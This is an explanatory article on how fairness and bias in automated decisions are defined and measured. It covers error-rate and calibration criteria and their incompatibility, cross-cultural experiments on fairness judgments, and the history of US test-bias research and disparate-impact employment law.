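# Whether fairness and bias have stable definitions, and what the impossibility theorems imply

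## What do "fair" and "biased" mean, and how are they measured?

Fairness is a moral standard for how people and institutions treat anyone their decisions affect. Bias, in its broadest sense, is a systematic departure from some standard, such as accuracy or the law. Philosophers, lawyers and statisticians have narrowed these everyday words in different ways, so a lawyer and a statistician can both call a hiring test biased and mean different things.

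Anyone who checks an automated system for unfairness has to choose a measure, and with it a definition of fairness. This choice became a public question in 2016, in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Defenders of COMPAS pointed out that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. The two sides were using different measures of fairness, and computer scientists soon proved that, outside special cases, no tool can be equal across groups on both.

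### Two distinctions about fairness

In 1974, the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished comparative justice, where what a person is due depends on how others stand, from non-comparative justice, where facts about that person are enough. A worker who earns less than a colleague with the same duties has a comparative complaint, while a man convicted of something he never did has a grievance regardless of what happened to anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* entry illustrates the distinction with a pie. If John is one of several people with a claim to it, his slice depends on how many others there are and what rule divides the pie among them. If someone has already promised him the whole pie, he is due all of it because of that promise.

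Treating people alike can conflict with giving each person what he or she deserves. Suppose several scholars deserve an honour about equally, but the rules don't allow enough honours for all of them. Honouring only some wrongs the rest by comparison, while honouring nobody treats them all alike but gives each less than he or she deserves.

Some writers use "fairness" only for complaints that compare one person's treatment with another's, and "justice" for complaints that don't. Similarly, in US constitutional law, the equal protection clause covers whether the state treats a person as well as it treats others, and the due process clause covers whether it treats the person as it should. People make both kinds of complaint about automated systems. Suppose a lender's model learns from a few past defaulters named Jamila to associate the name with default, and then turns down a creditworthy Jamila.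 She can object that the decision is inaccurate without mentioning any other applicant.

A fair procedure is also different from a fair outcome. The political philosopher John Rawls described three ways the two can be related. When the person who cuts a cake must take the last slice, the procedure guarantees the fair outcome of equal slices. A criminal trial aims to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, an outcome that is right independently of the trial, and it usually but not always succeeds. When a coin toss decides who bats first, neither outcome is right beforehand, and the outcome is fair only because the toss was fair.

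People also care about procedure for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research by the social psychologists Lind and Tyler, who found that people often cared more about being treated fairly by an institution than about the outcome. Equal outcomes also don't prove that a procedure is even-handed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another. The two effects cancel, so the group's overall results look the same as everyone else's, but its members still face a different decision rule.

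The two distinctions are independent. A complaint about procedure can be non-comparative, as when a defendant gets no hearing, or comparative, as when a defendant gets a shorter hearing than other defendants.

### Three uses of "bias"

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in an old, neutral sense, as deviation from a standard, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Their example is aerospace engineering in the United States, where women were 7.8% of the workforce. This deviates from women's share of the population. Whether it also deviates from a moral standard depends on what the right distribution of jobs would be and how the gap came about, and population figures alone cannot settle either question.

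Statisticians call an estimate biased if its average differs from the true value. The *Introduction* to *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of a shop whose estimated delivery times are consistently a few hours too early. If the estimates were off by the same amount but were too early as often as too late, they would be inaccurate but unbiased. This kind of bias doesn't necessarily wrong anyone. Statisticians sometimes choose a biased method because it can give steadier results on small samples.

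In ordinary speech, "biased" more often means prejudiced, or holding members of some group in lower regard. In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson (2024) imagines several evaluators who reject Mary, an applicant for graduate study in mathematics. Mr. T has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thought. Ms. O professes egalitarian principles but finds Mary less suitable, for reasons that would not hold up under questioning. This definition fits Mr. T exactly and Ms. O fairly well, but it fits Dr. R badly, because Dr. R looks only at test scores and avoids any information about gender. Yet if women score lower because they have less access to test preparation, Johnson thinks there is a case for calling Dr. R's method biased too.

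The textbook's chapter on *Relative notions of fairness* describes discrimination as treatment that systematically puts one social group at a disadvantage relative to others. The law forbids some of this, usually by naming protected characteristics such as race, sex, religion and disability. Discrimination can be unlawful even when it is unintentional. For example, an employer might require an accounting credential that members of one group hold more often than members of another. US lawyers call this "disparate impact", and lawyers elsewhere call it indirect discrimination. Whether the requirement is lawful depends largely on whether the job really needs the credential.

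A model can be unbiased in one of these senses and biased in another. Danks and London point out that a statistically unbiased model can still break a legal standard because it uses information the law forbids it to use. Removing that information may fix the legal bias but introduce a statistical one. A developer might even deliberately train a model on unrepresentative data so that it reflects how things ought to be rather than how they are.

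Philosophers disagree about whether "biased" is always a criticism. Thomas Kelly's book *Bias* (2022) defines bias as systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias*, Kelly allows the word a harmless sense, as in a biased coin, alongside the critical one, as in a biased referee. In *Comments on Kelly* (2025), Berker argues against positing the harmless sense. Johnson favours a neutral account on which biases are whatever steers a mind or machine to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Human vision, for instance, interprets images as if light came from above. The neutral reading is useful for measurement because it requires anyone who says "biased" to specify the standard.

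### One hundred people in a four-cell table

The statistical measures all come from counting people in a small table. In an invented example, a tool flags some of 100 defendants awaiting trial as high-risk, and two years later someone looks up which of the 100 have a new arrest. The new arrest is the target, the recorded outcome that the tool is built to predict.

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
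|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The 18 people in the top row with no new arrest are false positives. The 8 in the row below with a new arrest are false negatives. The other two cells hold the correct predictions. The five rates that follow differ mostly in their denominators.

| Rate | What it gives | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
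| Base rate | Share of the whole group with a new arrest | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Selection rate | Share of the whole group that the tool flags | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| False positive rate | Among people with no new arrest, the share wrongly flagged | 18 / 60 | 30% |
| False negative rate | Among people with a new arrest, the share the tool misses | 8 / 40 | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | Among people flagged, the share with a new arrest | 32 / 50 | 64% |

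The false positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse. Write Y = 1 for a new arrest, Y = 0 for none, and Ŷ = 1 for a flag. The false positive rate is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), the probability of a flag given no new arrest. The positive predictive value is P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), the probability of a new arrest given a flag. The textbook's chapter on *Classification* describes this as swapping the event and the condition. A defendant who will not be rearrested will care about the false positive rate, since it is the probability that the tool flags such a person anyway. A judge looking at a flag doesn't know whether the defendant will be rearrested, and so will want the positive predictive value.

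The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by everyone without the outcome, here 60. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on algorithmic fairness mistakenly divides by everyone flagged, which in this group would give 18 / 50, or 36%. That figure is 100% minus the positive predictive value. Under the entry's definition, two groups with equal positive predictive values would always have equal false positive rates, which would remove much of the disagreement between ProPublica and the defenders of COMPAS.

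Many tools produce a risk score, a number between 0 and 1 that is meant to give the probability that a person has the outcome. Whoever uses the tool picks a threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. With a higher threshold, the tool might flag only 30 of the 100 defendants, 24 of them correctly. The false positive rate would fall from 30% to 10% (6 / 60), and the false negative rate would double to 40% (16 / 40). Which threshold is better depends on how bad it is to detain someone needlessly and how bad it is to release someone who goes on to commit a crime, which the table doesn't measure.

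### From rates to fairness criteria

A fairness criterion is a proposed condition that a fair system must satisfy. Nearly all the statistical criteria require a chosen rate to be the same in each group, for example among men and among women. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists eleven of them, and three matter most. Researchers often call these criteria "definitions of fairness", though Hedden reads them more cautiously as proposed necessary conditions.

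Risk scores are calibrated within groups if, in every group, a fraction s of the people with score s have the predicted outcome. If 30 men have a score of 0.6, 18 of them should be arrested again, and if 50 women have that score, 30 of them should be. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that without calibration, people would have a reason to treat the same score differently for different groups. A judge would have such a reason if she knew that a score of 0.6 went with a 60% chance of arrest for men and a 40% chance for women.

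Calibration requires that, in every group, the fraction of people with a given score who have the predicted outcome match that score. Hedden notes a weaker version, which requires only that this fraction be the same in each group, even if it differs from the score. A tool can be fully calibrated and still be useless. Giving all 100 defendants in the example a score of 0.4 would be perfectly calibrated for that group but would not help the judge distinguish between them. For tools that flag people instead of scoring them, the nearest equivalent to calibration is equal positive predictive value across groups, also called predictive parity.

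Equal error rates, or "equalized odds", requires the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in each group, though the number of errors can differ. If a second group had 200 people, 50 of whom were arrested again, the tool would match its error rates for the first group by missing 10 of the 50 and wrongly flagging 45 of the other 150. The rationale is that people who later behave the same way should face the same chance of a mistake, regardless of group. Kleinberg and colleagues use a version for scores, which they call balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class. It requires the average score to be the same in each group among people who have the outcome, and likewise among people who do not.

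Equal selection rates, also called statistical or demographic parity, means that the tool flags or chooses the same share of each group. The calculation leaves out what people went on to do, which makes this the easiest of the three measures to check but is also the main objection to it. Hedden observes that if base rates differ between groups, a tool that predicted everyone perfectly would fail this test. The measure is more appealing when selection brings a benefit, such as a job or a loan, and the goal is for each group to get its share. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the law sometimes requires it, though they think it is often neither feasible nor desirable in risk assessment.

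All these criteria are about expected rates, but the rates observed in small groups are noisy. One extra false positive raises the false positive rate by less than two percentage points among the 60 defendants with no new arrest, but by almost 17 in a subgroup with only six such defendants. Ferrara found that standard checks on small subgroups, such as those defined by race, gender and age together, often flag noise as violations.

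Individual fairness compares people rather than groups, and requires that people who are similar with respect to a task receive similar treatment. Whether a decision meets this requirement depends on how similarity is defined. For example, an employer could claim to meet it by treating applicants alike whenever they would accept equally low pay.

### Why two verdicts of "unfair" may differ

A public defender might call the tool in the example unfair while a county official calls it fair. They might disagree for any of four reasons, each with a different remedy.

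They may disagree about the facts. The table records arrests, which are an imperfect measure of crime. Perhaps the defender thinks police watch some neighbourhoods much more closely than others, so the 40 new arrests reflect patrols as much as conduct, while the official treats the figures as an accurate measure of crime. They could still fully agree on what a fair tool would do, and better evidence about policing could, in principle, resolve their disagreement.

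The defender and the official may face different circumstances. In the defender's county a flag means jail, while in the official's it means an offer of help with housing or treatment. Eighteen false positives would put 18 people in jail needlessly in the defender's county, but in the official's they would only lead to 18 unneeded offers of help. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports a similar argument from the legal scholar Sandra Mayson and others, that an excess of false positives among Black defendants seems unfair to them if it leads to incarceration but not if it leads to services. The defender and the official might well agree if they considered the same county. Miller's *Two ways to think about justice* (2002) defends a general view of this kind, contextualism, which holds that different principles of justice apply in different contexts and that no master principle underlies them.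 On this view, someone who divides a cake equally and then gives the baking prize to the best baker is being consistent.

The defender and the official may instead apply different standards to the same facts in the same place. The defender compares false positive rates across groups, and the official checks calibration. Both can appeal to the maxim that like cases should be treated alike, but the defender takes like cases to be people who will stay out of trouble, while the official takes them to be people with the same score. Johnson reports that, on Kelly's account of bias, people often accuse each other of bias because they disagree about which norms are genuine.

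Finally, the defender and the official may be using one word for different concepts. The defender may mean that a client is in jail without having done anything to deserve it, which is a non-comparative complaint. The official replies that the tool treats all groups the same, which is a comparative defence and doesn't contradict the complaint. Similarly, a statistician may say that a model is unbiased, and a listener may take this to mean that nobody behind it was prejudiced. Philosophers separate this case from a clash of standards by distinguishing a concept, the shared general idea of fairness, from a conception, a worked-out account of what fairness requires. People with rival conceptions share the concept, so they are still arguing about the same thing.

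Real disputes often have several of these causes at once. One way to separate them is to remove each in turn, first by having both people consider the same county with the same data, then by asking each to restate the complaint without the words "fair" and "biased". If they still disagree, they hold different standards, and more data about arrests will not settle the dispute.

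## Do people in different societies judge the same things fair?

Two people or two societies can disagree about fairness because they differ over the facts, the circumstances, the standards or the concept. A survey that asks people in many countries whether incomes are fair can't separate these causes, since a Norwegian and a Kenyan are judging different economies. Economists have tried to avoid this problem by asking everyone to make the same small decision.

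### A $6 payment in 60 countries

The largest of these experiments, which Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) report in *Fairness Across the World*, involved more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The Quarterly Journal of Economics published it on 7 September 2026, according to a press release, AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*

Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) describe the design in slides of the same title. The polling company Gallup included the experiment in its 2018 World Poll, with at least 1,000 participants in each country. Each participant decided how to divide the pay of two real workers, whom the researchers had recruited online for a short job. One worker had earned $6 and the other nothing. The participant had no money at stake and could leave the $6 with the first worker, move $1.50 of it to the second, or give each worker $3.

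Each participant saw one of three versions, chosen at random. In the first, a lottery had decided which worker got the $6. In the second, the $6 had gone to the more productive worker. In the third, a lottery had again decided, but half of any money the participant took from the winner was lost, so an even split left each worker with $2 instead of $3.

The researchers measured the inequality that participants left in place by dividing the gap between the two incomes by their sum. This gives 1 if one worker keeps everything, 0.5 for the middle option and 0 for an even split. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* reports averages of 0.366 when luck decided the incomes, 0.678 when performance did, and 0.417 when luck did but redistribution was costly. Compared with the first case, participants accepted 85% more inequality when performance decided, but only 14% more when redistribution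 lost half of the money transferred. Mercer (2026) warns in *Merit or luck?* that the 85% figure compares two averages and does not mean that 85% of participants supported unequal pay.

Almås and colleagues use the choices to estimate how many people hold each of three views. Egalitarians think inequality is unfair whether it comes from luck or performance. Meritocrats object only to inequality from luck. Libertarians, in this study's sense, accept both. Each participant saw only one version, so a single choice can identify an egalitarian or a libertarian but not a meritocrat. The share of meritocrats comes from comparing groups of participants, using the method in *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022). Suppose 80% of people in some country leave the more productive worker with more money, and 30% leave the lottery winner with more. The 20% who equalise pay even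 when performance differed are the egalitarians, and the 30% who let the lottery stand are the libertarians. The share of meritocrats is the difference between 80% and 30%, which is 50%.

Worldwide, 37% of people are meritocrats, 37% libertarians and 27% egalitarians (rounded), according to the journal version's figures as reported in *The world's inequality paradox* (Rutar, 2026). The shares vary widely between countries. Meritocrats make up 70% of Canadians, 68% of Australians and 65% of Italians, while libertarians make up 71% of people in China, 64% in Vietnam and 63% in Uganda. Egalitarians are somewhat more common in poorer countries, but their share varies less.

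Most of the disagreement between countries is about luck. When a lottery had decided how money was divided, a large majority in Norway split it evenly, while a large majority in China left the division unchanged. Bertil Tungodden, who co-wrote the study, described a follow-up in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* in which adults could even out the rewards of two children. In China, people accepted unequal luck between five-year-olds almost as often as between adults, while in Norway almost nobody accepted it between five-year-olds.

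The results don't always match national reputations. In an earlier, similar experiment, Almås and colleagues found about the same share of meritocrats in the United States as in Norway. Americans accepted more inequality overall because more of them were libertarians and fewer were egalitarians. Across the 60 countries, the share of meritocrats tends to be higher in richer countries (its correlation with the logarithm of income per head is about 0.62). Nobody knows whether people come to approve of the institutions they grow up with or vote for institutions that match views they already hold.

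People within a country also disagree about what is fair. In both Canada and China, about three in ten people don't hold the majority view. Views differ by age and class too. In Norway, most fifth graders are egalitarians, but from seventh grade on most children are meritocrats. Norwegian 15-year-olds from families near the bottom in both income and education are more often egalitarian than their peers.

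### Different standards or different beliefs?

Every participant faced the same two workers and heard the same explanation of the pay gap, so the study comes close to holding facts and circumstances fixed. The remaining disagreement looks like a real difference in standards, the third of the four causes.

Tungodden told Science Norway that people in some cultures don't believe in luck and think every event happens for a reason. Someone who thinks that a lottery winner was meant to win may leave the $6 alone, and the study would count that choice as libertarian. But this person might also reject inequality due to chance, and disagree with a Norwegian only about the factual question of whether chance decided the lottery. Others may leave the money alone because they feel it isn't their place to interfere. According to AlphaGalileo, the team plans to study how these choices relate to religious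 belief. Until it does, the 71% for China is better evidence of people's choices than of their reasons.

Beliefs about facts matter even more outside the experiment, where nobody tells people why one household is richer than another. When Almås and colleagues asked participants about this, they found that people around the world think luck shapes inequality more than merit does. The 2020 slides add that people in rich countries put more weight on background factors (luck, inborn ability and family opportunities) than people elsewhere do. So people in the countries with the most meritocrats are also readier to doubt that the rich earned their position.

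Two meritocrats can therefore disagree about whether the same income gap is fair, because one thinks that high earners got there by effort and talent and the other thinks that they had the right parents. *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?* (Folkestad, 2026) describes a September 2026 comment article in which Cappelen and Tungodden give this as an important reason for disputes about redistribution. In the slides' preliminary analysis, people's standards and their beliefs were uncorrelated, so knowing that someone is a meritocrat would not help predict what they believe about the rich.

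### Bargaining games and children's refusals

Participants in the 60-country study decided for strangers and had nothing at stake themselves. Researchers in two older programmes studied what people will give up to avoid an unequal result that affects them.

The first study used the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a second, anonymous player, who can accept or refuse. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. If both players cared only about money, the second would accept any offer above zero, and the first, expecting this, would offer as little as possible. University students, who took part in most of the early experiments, usually offer between 40% and 50% of the money.

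Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001, *In Search of Homo Economicus*) tested whether this was true of people in general or only of students by recruiting players in 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries, including foragers, herders and small farmers. No group's overall play was purely selfish, but the groups differed far more than students had. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% in Lamalera, a whaling village in Indonesia. In some groups, hardly anyone refused even a very low offer. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people often refused offers of more than half, which the researchers connected to a local custom that accepting a large gift creates a debt.

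Individual traits such as age and wealth explained little of this variation, and differences between groups explained more. *In Search of Homo Economicus* links greater cooperation to how much people in a society buy and sell in markets and how much their livelihood depends on working with people outside the family. For example, whale hunting needs a large crew, while Machiguenga families can do most of their work alone.

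Circumstances may explain much of the gap, so 26% may not be the share the Machiguenga consider fair. Members of the research team write in Evonomics that life in small-scale societies revolves around kinship, reciprocity and status, whereas the games involve a brief exchange of cash with a stranger. A person who offers little and accepts any offer may be putting family ahead of strangers, and might share meat generously with a cousin. Offers reflect fear of refusal as well as fairness, which is one reason Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) also used the dictator game, in which the second player cannot refuse.

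The set-up of the game affects offers even within one country. The economist Bart Wilson, quoted in Language Log's *No word for fair?*, pointed out that changing the procedure moved average offers in the United States from 44% to 28%. That drop is about half the gap between the average offers in Lamalera and among the Machiguenga.

*The Ontogeny of Fairness in Seven Societies* (Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2015) reports the second programme, which tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair saw treats laid out for both of them and could pull one handle to accept the division or another to reject it. If the child rejected it, neither got anything. Some of the unequal divisions gave the deciding child one treat and the partner four, and others did the reverse.

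By middle childhood, children in all seven societies were turning down a single treat when the other child would get four. Only older children in Canada, Uganda and the United States turned down the larger share. A child who gives up one treat so that another child won't get four may have a sense of fairness, but may also just dislike having less. That dislike can't explain giving up four treats, so refusing the larger share is stronger evidence of a standard that applies to oneself as well as to others. Still, children in Mexico or Senegal who kept the four treats may have thought the division unfair and wanted the treats anyway, or they may have thought it wasteful to throw food away.

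The three studies used very different samples, but some findings recur. People are not purely selfish anywhere researchers have looked. Children in every society studied learn to object to getting less than a peer, and adults on the whole accept gaps due to performance more readily than gaps due to luck. People agree less about whether anyone has a claim to keep what they gain by luck, and about whether a person should refuse to get more than a peer. This disagreement doesn't by itself show that these questions have no right answer.

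### Is fairness an English idea?

Apart from the experiments, which record what people do with money and treats, there is a dispute about the word "fair" itself. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka (2006) argues in *English* that it expresses a concept peculiar to Anglo culture and has no equivalent in any other language. She found that the word is common in spoken British English, appearing 101 times per million words in one sample, compared with 33 for "just".

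Wierzbicka argues that "fair" applies to people who do things together under rules they can all recognise as good. On her analysis, a teacher can be fair because she works with her students, while a traditional king can be just but not fair because he rules over his subjects. Fairness often includes equal treatment but doesn't require it, so even an only child can call a father strict but fair. A father who forbids television before homework is fair if he allows it once the homework is finished.

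Wierzbicka also considers a seller in a Moroccan market who quotes each customer a different price. She thinks it would be ridiculous to call these prices unfair, because buyers and sellers there don't assume that constant, general rules apply. If speakers of another language lack that assumption altogether, they and English speakers may talk past each other, which is the fourth cause of differing verdicts. Yet the market example fits the second cause better, because an English speaker who knows how the market works wouldn't call the prices unfair either, but would call the same practice unfair in a supermarket.

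In a Language Log post of January 2009, the linguist Mark Liberman criticised both Wierzbicka's evidence and Wilson's use of it. Wilson had written that "fair" in this sense dates from the late eighteenth century, and that the concept is not necessarily found in every culture. Wierzbicka had traced "fair play" to the end of the sixteenth century, though she thought the modern idea of fairness came later. Liberman found the phrase about a hundred years earlier, in a fable by the Scottish poet Robert Henryson, who died in 1506. In the fable, a wolf asks the sheep that has been chasing it whether this is fair play. No game is involved, so the phrase already covered conduct in general.

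Liberman's broader objection is that how a language divides meanings among its words is weak evidence of how its speakers think. Wilson had argued that German *gerecht* isn't a match for "fair" because it can also mean "just" or "equitable". But "fair" has several meanings too, including "moderate", as in "fair-sized". Liberman argued that, by Wilson's reasoning, English speakers should tend to confuse fairness with moderate size. He also knew of no evidence that language, as opposed to other cultural differences or the set-up, changes how people play the ultimatum game. He nonetheless called Wierzbicka's scholarship serious, and read her claim as compatible with the view that all social mammals have some concept of fairness, though people's interpretation of it and its prominence in their culture vary.

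Wierzbicka may well be right on that weaker reading, but lacking a word is poor evidence of lacking the idea. The journalist James Surowiecki, whom Liberman quotes, noted that English has no word of its own for *Schadenfreude*, yet Americans still take pleasure in other people's failures. Participants in the 60-country study, who spoke dozens of languages, also did not need a word for "fair" to treat a lottery winner differently from a better worker.

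Translation is a bigger problem for questions that use the word "fair" or "unfair". Gallup also asked participants how far they agreed that economic differences between rich and poor in their country were unfair. A translator has to pick a word for "unfair", and a word closer to "unjust" might draw different answers from people with the same views. Swedish readers in a Language Log discussion disagreed about whether *rättvis* means "fair" or simply "just".

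### Caste, shared phones and missing records in India

Much of the research on fairness in automated systems started with American groups, data and law. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, examined whether that research's assumptions hold in India. They interviewed 36 researchers, activists and other experts who work with marginalised communities, and analysed how Indian institutions use algorithms. Their findings describe the conditions in which the systems operate, not what Indians in general consider fair.

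American audits usually compare groups by race and sex. In India, caste and religion are also major grounds of discrimination, and a model can pick up caste from a surname, a neighbourhood or an occupation. Without caste records, an auditor can't draw up a separate four-cell table for Dalits, whom other castes long treated as untouchable. A lending model could have equal error rates for men and women but turn down creditworthy Dalits far more often than other creditworthy applicants, and the audit would miss it.

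The records are less reliable too. Around half of Indians had no internet access at the time of the study, and women, rural people and Adivasis (members of indigenous communities) were especially likely to be offline. Many women share a phone with relatives, so what looks like one customer's history may belong to several people. An error rate can be no more accurate than the recorded outcomes used to calculate it, and it leaves out people missing from the data.

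These differences are mostly about facts and circumstances. An engineer in California and an activist in Delhi could both want equal error rates but disagree about whether a particular system achieves them, because only the engineer trusts the data. But some of the differences are about standards. India reserves a share of government jobs and public university places for historically disadvantaged castes and tribes, a policy closer in spirit to equal selection rates than to equal error rates. The US Supreme Court has held racial quotas in university admissions unlawful since 1978.

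## How have accepted tests of bias changed over time?

Standards of fairness also change within one country. Since the 1960s, American psychologists, judges and doctors have revised how they decide whether a test or formula is biased. Some of these revisions followed new findings, but most happened because people changed what they wanted a fair decision to achieve.

### College and job tests, 1966 to 1976

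The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination by larger employers and by universities that receive federal money. Employers and universities both relied on standardised tests, on which Black applicants scored lower on average than white applicants, and people soon asked whether the tests discriminated. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the definitions of fairness that researchers proposed in response, several of which computer scientists later reinvented.

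T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the testing company behind the SAT college entrance exam, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. She used the single straight line that best predicts college grades from test scores for all students together. She considered a test biased with respect to a group if that line consistently predicted grades that were too high or too low for the group's members. Cleary thought the word "unfair" fit best when the predictions were too low. She compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to earn, the opposite of what many critics had suspected. Hutchinson and Mitchell add that the grades may be more biased than the test.

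Robert Thorndike similarly objected in 1971 that Cleary's definition treated grades as a perfect and unbiased measure of success. He also argued that fairness depends on how a college uses scores, and proposed that the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same in each group. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed instead that, of the people in each group who would succeed, a college should select the same share, which is equivalent to requiring equal false negative rates.

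An invented example shows how these definitions can conflict. A college gives a pass-or-fail entrance test to 100 applicants from each of two groups, then admits all 200 to see how well the test predicts success. In group A, 40 of the 50 people who pass the test succeed at the college, as do 10 of the 50 who fail it. In group B, 16 of the 20 who pass succeed, as do 16 of the 80 who fail.

| Definition | What must be equal in each group | Group A | Group B | Verdict on the test |
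|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary | Success rate among people with the same result | 80% of passes, 20% of fails | 80% of passes, 20% of fails | Unbiased |
| Thorndike | People who pass / people who succeed | 50 / 50 = 1.00 | 20 / 32 = 0.63 | Unfair to group B |
| Cole | People who pass and succeed / people who succeed | 40 / 50 = 80% | 16 / 32 = 50% | Unfair to group B |

Thorndike and Cole would also want different remedies. To meet Thorndike's definition, the college could admit 32 people from group B instead of 20. If it chose the extra 12 at random from those it would otherwise reject, it could expect two or three of them to succeed. Cole's figure for group B would then rise from 50% to about 58%, still well below group A's 80%.

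Richard Darlington put the rival definitions into a common form in 1971. He asked how strongly a fair test's results should correlate with group membership, where a correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. In the example, group membership has a correlation of 0.18 with success, and test results have a correlation of 0.58 with success. Darlington's four definitions give four answers:

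- Divide the first correlation by the second, which gives 0.31. This corresponds to Cleary's definition.
- Use the first correlation as it is, 0.18. This corresponds to Thorndike's.
- Multiply the two, which gives 0.11. The idea is that group membership should have no effect on test results among people who are equally successful.
- Require a correlation of 0, which here means equal selection rates.

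The test's actual correlation with group membership is 0.31, so it meets only the first definition. Darlington proved that the first two definitions cannot both hold unless the test predicts success perfectly or success is unrelated to group membership, a result that anticipates the theorems published since 2016. He also found that, under the first definition, a poor test can separate the groups more sharply than a good one and still count as fair. If this test's correlation with success were only 0.3, for example, the "fair" correlation with group membership would rise to 0.61.

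In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to the subject. In the lead article, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick pointed out that a definition based on the people a college accepts has a converse based on the people it rejects, and that the two can conflict. Suppose the college in the example has room for only half as many people as would succeed, and so admits 25 from group A and 16 from group B. Thorndike's ratio is 0.5 in both groups (25 / 50 and 16 / 32). But the number of people rejected, divided by the number who would not succeed, is 1.5 in group A (75 / 50) and about 1.24 in group B (84 / 68). The decision is therefore fair by Thorndike's ratio but not by its converse, and his argument gives no reason to count only acceptances.

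Petersen and Novick concluded in 1976 that parity between groups was unworkable as a definition of fairness and could permit the discrimination it was meant to correct. They recommended that institutions assign a value to each possible result, such as admitting someone who succeeds or rejecting someone who would have, and choose the policy with the highest expected value. An institution that wanted to reduce disadvantage could give that goal an explicit weight. Darlington had already made a similar suggestion, that policymakers state how much they valued group membership. Hutchinson and Mitchell found that the 1976 article had rejected equal error rates on the mistaken ground that they require equal base rates. The conflict between Thorndike's ratio and its converse, however, is real.

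Research on statistical definitions of test fairness nearly stopped after that issue. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, researchers had competing definitions and no clear way to tell when one was preferable. Cole wrote in 2001 that the work had produced no agreed method for telling whether a test was fair, and that testing professionals and the public often had different ideas of fairness. By the mid-1970s several researchers had also concluded that statistics could not settle the choice among definitions, because it depended on values, including how far to compensate people for disadvantage.

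Many test designers began examining individual questions for bias instead. Under a 1979 definition, a question is unbiased if people of equal ability are equally likely to answer it correctly, whatever their group. This kind of bias was easier to study because designers could use the total test score to measure ability, although this assumes that the test as a whole is fair.

Thorndike's doubt about grades was factual, but most of the change over the decade was in the standard of fairness. Cleary wanted predictions to be equally accurate for each group, while Thorndike and Cole wanted capable people in each group to have a comparable chance of a place, a disagreement that better data on the SAT could not have resolved.

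### Hiring law from Griggs to 2026

While psychologists debated definitions of bias, the US Supreme Court gave employers a legal one in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs well. It held that Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

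This was the start of disparate-impact liability in American employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies turned it into detailed instructions, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Guidelines include the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Narla, 2026, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*). If an employer hires 30 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.67. The employer would have to hire at least 24 of the women to reach 0.8.

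The rule loosely requires equal selection rates, but an employer who falls short of it can still defend the hiring test by showing that the test is related to the job. Researchers now often apply the 0.8 threshold in other fields, including lending, though Narla points out that lending law has not adopted it.

Some institutions responded by adjusting scores. From 1981, the US Employment Service ranked each test-taker only against members of the same ethnic group, which was known as race-norming. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, this became highly controversial, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The same Act wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII. A worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker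 can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The ban on treating people differently by race conflicted with the rules on disparate impact in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had given its firefighters a promotion exam for captain, which 16 of 25 white candidates passed (64%) but only 3 of 8 Black candidates (37.5%). The ratio of these pass rates was 0.59, well below four-fifths, but the numbers were so small that two more Black candidates passing would have raised it to 0.98. The city discarded the results for fear of a disparate-impact lawsuit, and firefighters who had done well sued. The Court ruled for them by five votes to four. It held that an employer could not discard results because of race without strong evidence that keeping them would make it liable, and that a statistical disparity alone was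 not enough.

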